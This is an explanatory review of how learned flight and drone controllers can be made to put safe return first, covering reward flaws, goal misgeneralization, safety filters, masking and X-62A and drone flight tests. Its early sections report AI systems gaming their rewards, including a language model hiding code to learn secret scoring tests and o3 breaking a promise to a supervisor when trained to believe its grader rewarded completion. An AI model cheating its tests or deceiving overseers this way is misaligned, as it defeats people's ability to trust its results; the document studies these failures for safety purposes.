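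Even a well-chosen reward can fail if the simulator is faulty. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts one of the oldest examples, which involved aircraft recovery. In 1997, a researcher named Feldt tried to design a mechanism that would stop aircraft quickly but safely as they landed on a carrier. He used digital evolution, which repeatedly alters candidate designs and keeps the best. He expected it to take many generations, but designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force that would have destroyed a real aircraft, but it was so large that it overflowed the simulator's calculation, and the program scored the result as excellent braking.

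The same weakness is less obvious in simulators that learn from data. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game Doom and then trained an agent inside the imitation. Dharna and colleagues relate that the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In a learned simulator of air defences, a policy might similarly learn manoeuvres that stop the missiles from launching, and its high survival rate would not carry over to real missile sites.

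The problem persists in more capable models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 test in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. In its intermediate answers, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests used for scoring. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

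Ranking recovery above kills does not protect the aircraft if the program that detects recovery is faulty. Suppose the simulator records a landing whenever the aircraft touches the ground within the base, at any speed. A weighted sum then rewards a crash on the runway, and a strict ordering ranks that crash above every kill. A stricter priority therefore makes the definition of a landing more important. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log the real measures of success separately from the training reward. For an aircraft, these would include touchdown speed and landing damage, and someone should inspect them even when the score is high.

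### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An aircraft may also learn the wrong goal when the reward and the simulator are both correct. Suppose a radio beacon stands at the base in every training flight, and the designer rewards only a safe landing at the base. A policy that flies to the beacon and lands beside it earns the same reward in training as one that flies to the base. If the base later moves in service and the beacon stays behind, the first policy still lands safely, but at the beacon instead of the base.

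*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the term as a failure in which a system is capable of pursuing the intended goal in a new situation but pursues another goal that was consistent with its training. The beacon-follower fits this definition because it flies well but pursues the wrong goal. An aircraft that crashes because it cannot handle a crosswind lacks skill, which is a different problem.

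No method of ranking recovery first can distinguish the two policies in training. Raising the landing reward from 3,000 points to a million adds the same amount to both scores. Under a strict ordering, the policies tie on recovery, and if the method sets a minimum chance of recovery, both meet it. Only a flight with the beacon and the base in different places can reveal the difference.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the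 failure.

Small variations in training may not be enough. In a second experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in a maze. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. By analogy, moving the touchdown point along a single runway might do little to teach an aircraft that its base can be somewhere else.

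An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the goal instead of the goal itself. In a third game, opening chests earned points, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agent still tended to gather them all before opening the remaining chests. Similarly, if escaping the enemy was always the hard part of getting home in training, an aircraft might keep flying away from the enemy after it was safe, and run out of fuel.

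How often does training have to include the telling cases? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a theoretical answer. Scale the rewards so that the return is always between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training situations that can separate the right goal from the wrong one, and suppose training ends within ε of the best possible average. If

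α ≤ ε,

then a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as nearly optimal. If the beacon is away from the base on one training flight in 1,000, the beacon-follower loses a 3,000-point landing on that flight, or 3 points per flight on average. That is easy to overlook when a single kill is worth 100. A million-point landing would raise the average loss to 1,000 points, but it would still be 0.1% of the reward for landing, and the network's errors would grow along with it.

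The theorem shows that the failure is possible, but experiments are needed to show when it happens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice in three kinds of maze, varying the share of telling cases from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on randomly generated mazes, the mice pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

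They also tested a remedy based on *regret*, the difference between the best score achievable in a situation and the score the policy gets. A separate part of the training program searches for situations with high regret and presents them more often. The one flight in 1,000 with a misplaced beacon would have high regret, because the aircraft could have earned 3,000 points and earned none. In the maze experiment, every regret-based method learned the right goal when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the original mazes.

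The weak point is estimating the best achievable score. One version used the highest score the policy had ever reached in that situation. In the game with keys and chests, good scores were rare in the cases that mattered, so the estimates were too low and the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The same could happen with an aircraft that had never managed to land at a second airfield. Its best recorded score there would be zero, so its estimated regret would also be zero, and the program would not select that landing for practice. When the researchers calculated the best score exactly, the same method worked at every nonzero share they tested, but that calculation is impossible for a realistic air war.

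The remedy also depends on designers being able to generate cases that show whether the aircraft has learned the intended goal, and to score them correctly. For recovery, they would need to simulate closed runways, moved bases, false beacons and diversions to other airfields, but most published air combat simulations have no base.

### Models that side with their grader

A language model can learn a more unusual wrong goal, which is to score well with whatever is grading it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what its developers want.

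The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour measured how much the model's conduct depended on its beliefs about the grader.

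In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. Late in training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose as training went on.

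This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in a language model, but it applies to flight controllers only to a limited extent. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as requiring a model to represent its grader and act on beliefs about it, and they restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A typical flight controller receives positions, speeds and fuel levels. It has not been trained on text about graders and has no obvious way to form a belief about one. An aircraft could learn to circle to avoid penalties without any such belief. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), makes the same distinction for language models, noting that a model can exploit its reward through a narrow habit without reasoning about how the reward works.

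A flight controller can learn to act differently when scoring is about to stop. Suppose every simulated flight ends after ten minutes and the network receives the elapsed time as an input. In the last minute, an attack that leaves the aircraft without enough fuel to get home brings no penalty, because the simulation ends before the crash. The policy may learn to make such attacks whenever the clock approaches ten minutes, even on a real flight with an hour to go. Designers can test for this by repeating the same simulated situation with only the clock changed.

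The o3 result would be more directly relevant if a language model planned the mission or gave orders to the flight controller. Such a model might well have beliefs about who was assessing its plans and what they rewarded. The model would need its own test, with recovery and kills instead of honesty and finished code, because a tendency measured on programming tasks may be stronger or weaker in mission planning.

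## Experiments with hard limits and safety filters

A designer can forbid any action that would make a safe return impossible, instead of giving recovery more points. The policy then chooses among the remaining actions and cannot take a forbidden one, however many kills it would bring. Published air combat simulations rarely include a base, so the most useful experiments involve civilian drones, which have to land before their batteries run out.

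### Landing before the battery is empty

Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2020), in *UAV Coverage Path Planning under Varying Power Constraints using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated camera drone to photograph target areas on a grid and then land. It started each flight with enough battery for 25 to 75 moves. It earned points for each new target cell it covered, lost a little for each move, and received a penalty if the battery ran out before it landed. Separate software blocked moves into no-fly zones but did not help the drone get back, so only the points and penalties trained it to return.

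The researchers tested the trained policies from every starting position and at every battery level. The drone landed on 99.37%, 99.78% and 98.26% of flights on the three maps. A drone flying random missions would last about 57 flights on average at the lowest rate and about 450 at the highest.

On the map with the lowest rate, the policy first learned to land but stayed too close to the landing zone to find the targets. Then it found the targets but stopped coming back. It learned to do both only later. Theile and colleagues attribute the middle phase to the discount factor of 0.95. At that value, a crash 37 moves away counts for only 15% of its penalty, and a drone on a 75-move flight may have to turn back about 37 moves before its battery runs out. They suggest that a real drone would probably need a safety controller to force it home when the policy didn't turn back in time.

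*Learning to Recharge* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2023) implements this rule through *action masking*, which stops the policy from choosing forbidden actions. The drone can land, recharge and take off again until it has covered every target. The strictest mask also forbids any move that would leave the drone unable to reach a landing zone. With 20 steps of battery left, the drone may enter a cell only if it could then fly to a landing zone and land within 19 steps.

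The researchers compared four levels of masking, training three policies at each. A crash or other violation subtracted 5 points, while covering a cell earned 0.01.

| Forbidden actions | Violations late in training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two policies never took off, and one flew out and never returned | None |
| Meaningless actions, such as taking off while flying | 10–20% | None |
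| Those, and moves into no-fly zones | 5–10% | 90–95% |
| Those, and moves that rule out a return | None | Nearly all |

The penalty was the same at every level, so this is good evidence that the mask caused the difference. But the grid was an ideal setting for a mask, because every move used exactly one unit of battery.

Raising the discount factor also caused a problem in the experiment. The researchers normally increased it during training so that the drone would plan further ahead, but without the full mask this made crashing the best option. A discount factor close to 1 preserves more of the value of a distant landing reward, but it also increases the total penalty for time. The drone lost 0.02 points at each step. At a discount factor of 0.99, flying forever loses 2 points in total, which is less than the penalty for a crash. Above 0.996 it loses more than 5, so a drone that has not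 yet learned to finish its task does better by crashing at once.

On the training maps, the fully masked policy finished in about 18% fewer steps than a hand-written rule of always flying to the nearest safely reachable target. On an unfamiliar map with a long barrier across the middle, the policy completed only 27.5% of its missions. The mask still prevented the drone from running out of battery, but a masked drone can take off, cover nothing new, land, recharge and repeat the same flight until time runs out.

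More recent drone studies still use a mix of methods. *UAV Trajectory and Bandwidth Allocation for Efficient Data Collection* (2026) relies on penalties, including one for running out of battery before landing that increases with distance from the landing zone. *FM-EAC* (2025) switches agricultural drones to a separate return-to-home task when their predicted battery level is too low, and they keep collecting data on the way. *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steers its policy towards feasible manoeuvres but does not rule out every violation. When one occurs, the simulator subtracts points and returns the aircraft to its previous position, which is impossible in real flight.

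*Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested a battery rule on real drones, though with a conventional planner instead of a learned policy. Every second or so, each drone plans the next two seconds of its mission followed by a flight to the charging station. If the battery would stay above a reserve throughout, the drone adopts the new plan. Otherwise it continues with its last approved plan, which also ends at the charging station.

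In a simulation of this system, four drones made eight charging visits without falling below the minimum energy limit. When the researchers removed the battery check and kept only a rule that spaced out the visits, the drones made four visits and fell below the limit four times. The real drones also stayed within the limit, but they flew indoors, where motion-capture cameras measured their positions precisely. In a larger simulation, 30 drones came back with about 3% of their charge left, which is efficient but leaves very little room for error.

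### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to any controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes it as a filter between the main controller and the aircraft. Engineers design the filter separately, so they can verify it without having to verify the neural network. A filter that protected an aircraft's return would have four parts:

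1. The *monitor* reads the aircraft's position, fuel and other measurements, along with the action the policy proposes.
2. The *safe set* contains every state from which the aircraft can still get home.
3. The *switching condition* predicts the result of the proposed action and lets it go ahead only if the aircraft would remain in the safe set.
4. The *backup controller*, usually a simple and well-tested autopilot, takes over in all other cases and flies the aircraft home.

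In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways of defining the safe set. An explicit filter uses a formula that engineers write in advance. An implicit filter simulates the backup controller taking over and checks that the flight stays safe. The explicit filter is faster, but it is hard to write a formula that is not too cautious. Some filters make the smallest safe correction to the policy's command instead of handing full control to the backup controller.

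Suppose an aircraft is 300 km from base, flies at 600 km/h and burns 20 kg of fuel a minute. The flight home takes 30 minutes and 600 kg. With a reserve of 200 kg, the backup controller has to take over at 800 kg. Since the aircraft burns 2 kg per kilometre, the safe set contains every state in which

fuel in kg ≥ 2 × distance in km + 200.

The filter has to look ahead. An aircraft flying away from base with 830 kg of fuel at 300 km is still inside the set, but a minute later it will have 810 kg at 310 km, where it needs 820 kg. If the filter checks once a minute, the backup controller must therefore take over at 830 kg.

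A headwind of 100 km/h on the way home cuts the aircraft's ground speed to 500 km/h. The flight then takes 36 minutes and burns 720 kg of fuel, which raises the switching point to 920 kg. If the filter assumes still air and waits until 800 kg, the aircraft uses part of its reserve and lands with 80 kg left. At 600 km from base, the reserve is not enough. The filter would switch at 1,400 kg, which lasts 70 minutes, but the flight against the wind takes 72, so the aircraft would come down about 17 km short of the runway.

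The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the wind estimate, and a fixed reserve covers a smaller error in that estimate the farther the aircraft is from base. The designer could always assume a strong headwind, but at 300 km, allowing for a headwind of 150 km/h raises the switching point to 1,000 kg and leaves the aircraft ten fewer minutes for its mission.

A filter with an accurate model can restrain even an unsafe controller. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested a simulated spacecraft with a controller designed to push against its safety limits, and the filter kept the spacecraft within all of them for the full 2,000 seconds. But filters can also fail in simulation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that it was common to find scenarios in which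 two existing switching rules allowed safety violations. A switching rule trained by reinforcement learning stayed safe in the same scenarios, but a learned rule is harder to verify, which removes much of the reason for having a separate filter.

The choice of filter can also determine whether the mission succeeds. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters on a simulated robot trying to pass a moving obstacle in a narrow hallway with a side pocket for shelter. With two of them, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. These filters left the main controller in charge on 55.3% and 28.8% of steps. The third, called gatekeeper, sheltered the robot once and let it leave as soon as it would still be able to retreat later. It left the main controller in charge on 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached its goal. The battery rule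 that Naveed and colleagues tested uses gatekeeper.

Most safety filters keep a system within its limits without ensuring that it reaches a destination, as Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) note in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*. At each step, their software uses a learned policy's estimate of its future reward to choose between that policy and a fallback controller that provably reaches the goal. They prove that the combination also reaches the goal under stated assumptions, but it does not prevent violations along the way. A filter that only kept an aircraft clear of the ground would let it circle until it ran out of fuel. The fuel rule brings the aircraft home only because its backup controller flies all the way to the runway.

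### Dependence on the filter

If a safety filter always turns the aircraft round in time, the policy may never learn to do so itself. Hamilton and colleagues, whose team included members of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested for this by training 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Docking resembles landing in that the spacecraft had to arrive slowly and obey a speed limit that fell as it got closer. The researchers tested every trained agent with the filter on and off.

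The table shows docking success for agents trained with PPO and an implicit filter. Some of them lost a few points whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

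Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. Two agents with identical set-ups could differ in whether they became dependent because of the random numbers used in training. Penalizing agents when the filter intervened made dependence less likely, presumably because an agent without the penalty loses nothing by speeding and letting the filter slow it down.

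An agent can depend on the safety filter even if its success rate barely changes when the filter is turned off. In two-dimensional docking tests with an explicit filter, agents trained without the penalty docked 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt, while agents trained with the penalty broke one about once per attempt.

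One training method that did especially badly recorded the filter's corrections as if the agent had chosen them, so that the agent would learn from the safe actions. On the pendulum task with PPO, agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter on but only 65 on average with it off.

Training without a filter and penalising violations was the most consistent method across all the experiments. This suggests that a filter is more valuable in flight than in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

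*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports an even sharper drop with simulated quadrotors. The task was to follow a figure of eight that went slightly outside the permitted area, and the maximum score was 250. Policies trained with a filter and a modest penalty for corrections scored 214 with the filter on and 31 with it off. With a penalty ten times larger, the average was 211 either way. All the policies still broke the limits with the filter off, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

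Adding a filter only after training also has drawbacks. Policies trained without a filter or any penalty scored 222 on their own and 200 once the filter was added, because they had not learned to avoid its corrections. They also broke the limits on 83% of training steps, compared with 0.22% for policies trained with the filter. In later tests on a real quadrotor, training with the filter raised the score from 264 to as much as 316 out of 375. Training without the filter but with a penalty for violations scored nearly as high, at 312.

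Recent work tends to accept some dependence on the filter and keep it on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues that using the same filter in training and in operation is critical, because the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce the performance a safe policy can eventually reach. That result cannot hold for a filter that also blocks useful safe actions, as the fuel rule does when it assumes too much wind. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), disabling the filter and its penalty tripled one measure of a simulated quadrotor's deviation, from 2.33 to 6.99.

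If a policy depends on the filter, the filter becomes a single point of failure for the aircraft. Should the filter stop working, such a policy might keep flying until the aircraft ran out of fuel, while one that had learned to turn for home would probably still do so. Testing the policy in simulation with the filter off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, would be an inexpensive way to find out whether it depends on the filter.

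### How often learned limits fail

A constrained policy is trained to stay within its limit by a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, but no filter stops it from breaking that limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attributed violations during training to the multiplier's tendency to oscillate and overshoot. They proposed adjusting the multiplier with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a method used in autopilots.

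The PID correction does not always help. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* measured violations while simulated cars learned two tasks. On the harder task, the violation rate was 90% with the ordinary multiplier, 85% with PID and 50% with the paper's own method. On the other, it was 47% with the ordinary multiplier, 53% with PID and 21% with the paper's method. *CSPO* (2026) found that a low starting value for the multiplier could cause prolonged violations, while a high one often made the policy too cautious.

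Violations during simulator training do no harm if the final policy is safe. But *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found that some Lagrangian methods behaved differently in training and in later tests, including in how well they met their limits. These methods learn partly from the stored experience of earlier versions of the policy, which may no longer match what the current policy does.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods of safe reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, and none was best on all of them. The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded safety costs while a simulated car learned to reach a goal, and its results show how much such an average can hide.

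| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded on 10% of runs | Cost exceeded on 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrange multiplier with PID | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version had a lower average cost than the unconstrained policy but did worse on the most dangerous 1% of runs. Sauté, the paper's own method, gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input. It reduced the cost almost to zero and lowered the task score only from 2.96 to 2.81. But *SteinGate* (2026) found that versions of Sauté built on PPO still went over the limit frequently, though by less than the Lagrangian methods, which stayed above it for long periods.

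Removing dangerous actions works more reliably when the designer knows the risks. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. Without protection, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. The researchers calculated the risk of every action in every state and masked any action whose risk exceeded a threshold of 1% or 0.1%. Agents trained with this mask earned a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents.

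### What a filter cannot cover

If all three options in the earlier choice between going home, attacking one target and attacking two left plenty of fuel, a fuel filter would allow any of them. A policy trained only to score kills would then attack both targets and lose the aircraft on 15 flights in 100. To guard against enemy fire, the filter would need a model of what the enemy can do.

Another experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* used a mask calculated on the assumption that an adversary would always make the most dangerous move. The masked agent could concentrate on its task, while the adversary kept catching the unmasked one. The researchers could calculate this mask because the game was small and they knew every position and move in it. An air force can make known missile sites into no-fly zones, but it doesn't know where every launcher is, and a filter that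 assumed one might be anywhere would keep the aircraft on the ground.

Sensor faults can defeat a filter even when its rule is correct. Suppose the filter allows for the 100 km/h headwind and switches at 920 kg, but the fuel gauge reads 250 kg too high. The tanks hold only 670 kg, and the aircraft comes down about 21 km short of base. If designers know the largest possible error, they can add it to the reserve, but the error from a stuck gauge has no such limit. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) treats sensor noise, false data and physical attacks as separate problems that need their own defences. It also notes that many safety methods unrealistically assume perfect knowledge of the aircraft's state.

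A filter also has to start from a state that it can handle. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this as a condition of its guarantee. Damage or a fuel leak can leave an aircraft 300 km from base with 500 kg of fuel, enough for only 250 km. A mask like the drone's would then forbid every move. A backup controller designed only to return to base would crash 50 km short, even if there were a friendly runway 200 km away in another direction. If no runway is within reach, the designer needs another rule for where the aircraft should come down.

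## Flight tests and aircraft in service

In the best-documented flight tests of learned combat policies, a human pilot flew the aircraft back to base. Uncrewed aircraft rely mainly on autopilots and pre-programmed routes to return, and these are separate from any learned combat policy. In real aircraft, people and written rules therefore give recovery its priority, and there is very little flight evidence on whether a reward function could do this instead.

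### The X-62A dogfights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. Developers first loaded AI agents into it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights, and that month the jet fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Defense One (2024) reports that two pilots stayed on board for safety. They could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024).

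That result is good, but it covers only a narrow part of a flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyzes the safety of another narrow test, in which a neural network flies as a wingman. The test starts after a human pilot has flown into the test range and ends before the pilot flies out. The paper calls the safety pilot the last line of safety and notes that an operational system would need much more analysis.

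Aerospace America describes a similar pattern in the missile-evasion flights of 2025. The crew flew the takeoff manually, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". Once the simulated missile had hit or missed, or the agent had exceeded a safety limit, the crew took over and landed or set up the next run. Because the crew handled the return, no agent had to weigh the flight home against other goals. In one run, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over. The crew floated out of their seats, and the jet then went into a dive. They could have taken over if the dive had become dangerous, but an uncrewed aircraft would have had only its software limits to protect it.

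### What is public about rewards and limits

None of these accounts gives the points for a kill or the penalty for a loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports only that training over billions of simulations "rewarded" the agents for doing the right thing. At first, the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the agents consistently beat human pilots while flying in ways that might have broken a real jet. The team added structural limits before the live flights.

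More is public about the other limits. Shield AI, which supplied some of the agents and had earlier bought the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, lists criteria for stopping a live engagement in *Autonomy for the World*. They included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes "safety trips", code that defines the permitted flight envelope and helps to prevent collisions. The agents broke none of the training rules during the campaign.

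Written limits matter here because a safety pilot may have no time to act. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart.

Shield AI also required an agent to meet two targets before it flew: kills in more than 90% of the matches it began on the offensive, and deaths in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The second target resembles a minimum survival chance of 0.90, although it applies to a fight rather than a whole flight. An aircraft that only just met it would last about ten defensive fights on average. Shield AI gives no limit on deaths while attacking, when a reward for kills would encourage the most risk.

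In early flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the opponent, and engineers built the limit into training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. It doesn't say whether the limit was a penalty or a hard rule, so the case doesn't help much in choosing between them.

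The results of the 2023 dogfights are classified, and the public accounts omit how often the automatic limits activated. A flight where the pilot never touched the switch could still have included many automatic corrections, and the docking experiments described earlier showed that a policy can come to depend on such corrections.

### Live sensors and standard F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, objected that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested airspace and uncooperative opponents. Tests in April 2026 addressed the lack of real-world sensors by using an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 jet. An AI agent used the data to steer the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight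 flights, but does not give the number of attempts or say whether the crew intervened.

A parallel programme tested the rules for keeping the jet within the limits its operators set. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* does not report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

The Air Force and DARPA are also converting standard F-16s in a programme called VENOM. According to *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026), ground tests and simulation began in 2024, airworthiness flights followed in June 2026, and an AI agent first controlled one of the jets in July. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with a switch. The conversion kit operates the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software (DARPA, 2026), which presumably makes it easier to keep the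 F-16's existing protections.

The announcement does not describe a reward function or report the number of flights or interventions. For now, the pilot decides when the aircraft returns to base. James Valpiani, then the DARPA programme manager, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

### A safety filter on a real fighter

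Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a much fuller account of a safety filter that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the pilot's command with one from a backup controller:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises to 1 at the edge. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second towards a forbidden area, and the backup commands 20 degrees a second away from it. With λ at 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the area at 10 degrees a second, but with λ at 0.9 it rolls away at 14 degrees a second.

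The researchers set a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary that the jet was not allowed to cross and limits on g-force. A human pilot then tried to break these limits. The altitude and boundary limits held at all 14 test points across five flights. The g-force went over its limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded less simply than the filter's model predicted.

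This is strong evidence that a filter can restrain an uncooperative controller on a full-size jet, and the result probably carries over to a learned policy that issues the same kinds of command. But the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. The limits also did not cover fuel or distance from base. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which would point an outbound aircraft towards home without flying it back to base.

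### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 has an older system that can override its pilot. Since 2014 the Air Force has equipped F-16s with automatic ground-collision avoidance, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

Singletary and colleagues identify flying a working aircraft into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 deaths. Hard turns can make pilots black out or lose their bearings. In 2016, a trainee passed out in a turn and the jet dived towards the ground. The automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive while the instructor was still calling on the trainee to recover.

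By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving about ten F-16s and their pilots. Counting a save requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered without help, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. No learned combat policy has a comparable record.

The designers ranked the system's goals in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore activates only at almost the last moment, when it takes full control. Because it does nothing on nearly every flight, giving it absolute priority has almost no effect on the mission.

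A similar rule for the whole flight home would be harder to write, because missile launchers and winds are less predictable than mountains. It would have to take effect earlier and be based on worse information, so it would interrupt missions that would have ended safely.

### When the radio link fails

Uncrewed aircraft in service give recovery a simple form of priority when they lose contact with their operators. The crew loads a lost-link route before take-off and updates it as the mission progresses. Typically, once the link has been down for a set time, the aircraft breaks off its task regardless of how many targets are available, flies to a safe altitude and follows the route to a place where contact is likely to return. If contact does not return, the aircraft continues to its base or another chosen location.

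Following the route does not guarantee recovery. Some aircraft can land themselves, but others need an operator with a working radio link and, without one, may circle until they run out of fuel. The route can also become dangerous if a threat appears along it and nobody can send an update.

The software may also fail to follow the route. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It should have returned to its airfield, but it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city. Operators regained control from another ground station after about half an hour and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault that had stopped the aircraft from following its return procedure.

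In January 2017, the US Army lost contact with a Shadow, a small surveillance drone, after launching it from Fort Huachuca in Arizona. The Army assumed it had crashed nearby. It turned up days later in a tree near Denver, more than 600 miles away.

Neither aircraft had a learned policy or a reward for kills, and nothing suggests that either strayed because of a competing goal. The Fire Scout's instructions already gave priority to returning home, but the software did not carry them out. Even a learned policy with a perfect ranking would depend on the same kinds of code, sensors and navigation.

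### The YFQ-42A crash

In the newest uncrewed combat aircraft, flying is separate from fighting. The YFQ-42A is one of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will accompany crewed fighters. According to The Aviationist (2026), the first generation of these drones can taxi, take off, patrol along set waypoints, return to base and land semi-autonomously.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* distinguishes the flight software, which includes the autopilot, from the mission software, or "AI pilot". The mission software turns basic directions from a human into specific manoeuvres and passes them to the flight software. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes a test in which an operator on the ground sent commands to the mission software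 for more than four hours. The flight software is an obvious place for a rule on recovery, since it could reject a command that would leave too little fuel to return, but the public accounts do not indicate whether it does.

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses these figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces, so an error can make it correct too much or too little. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed in May.

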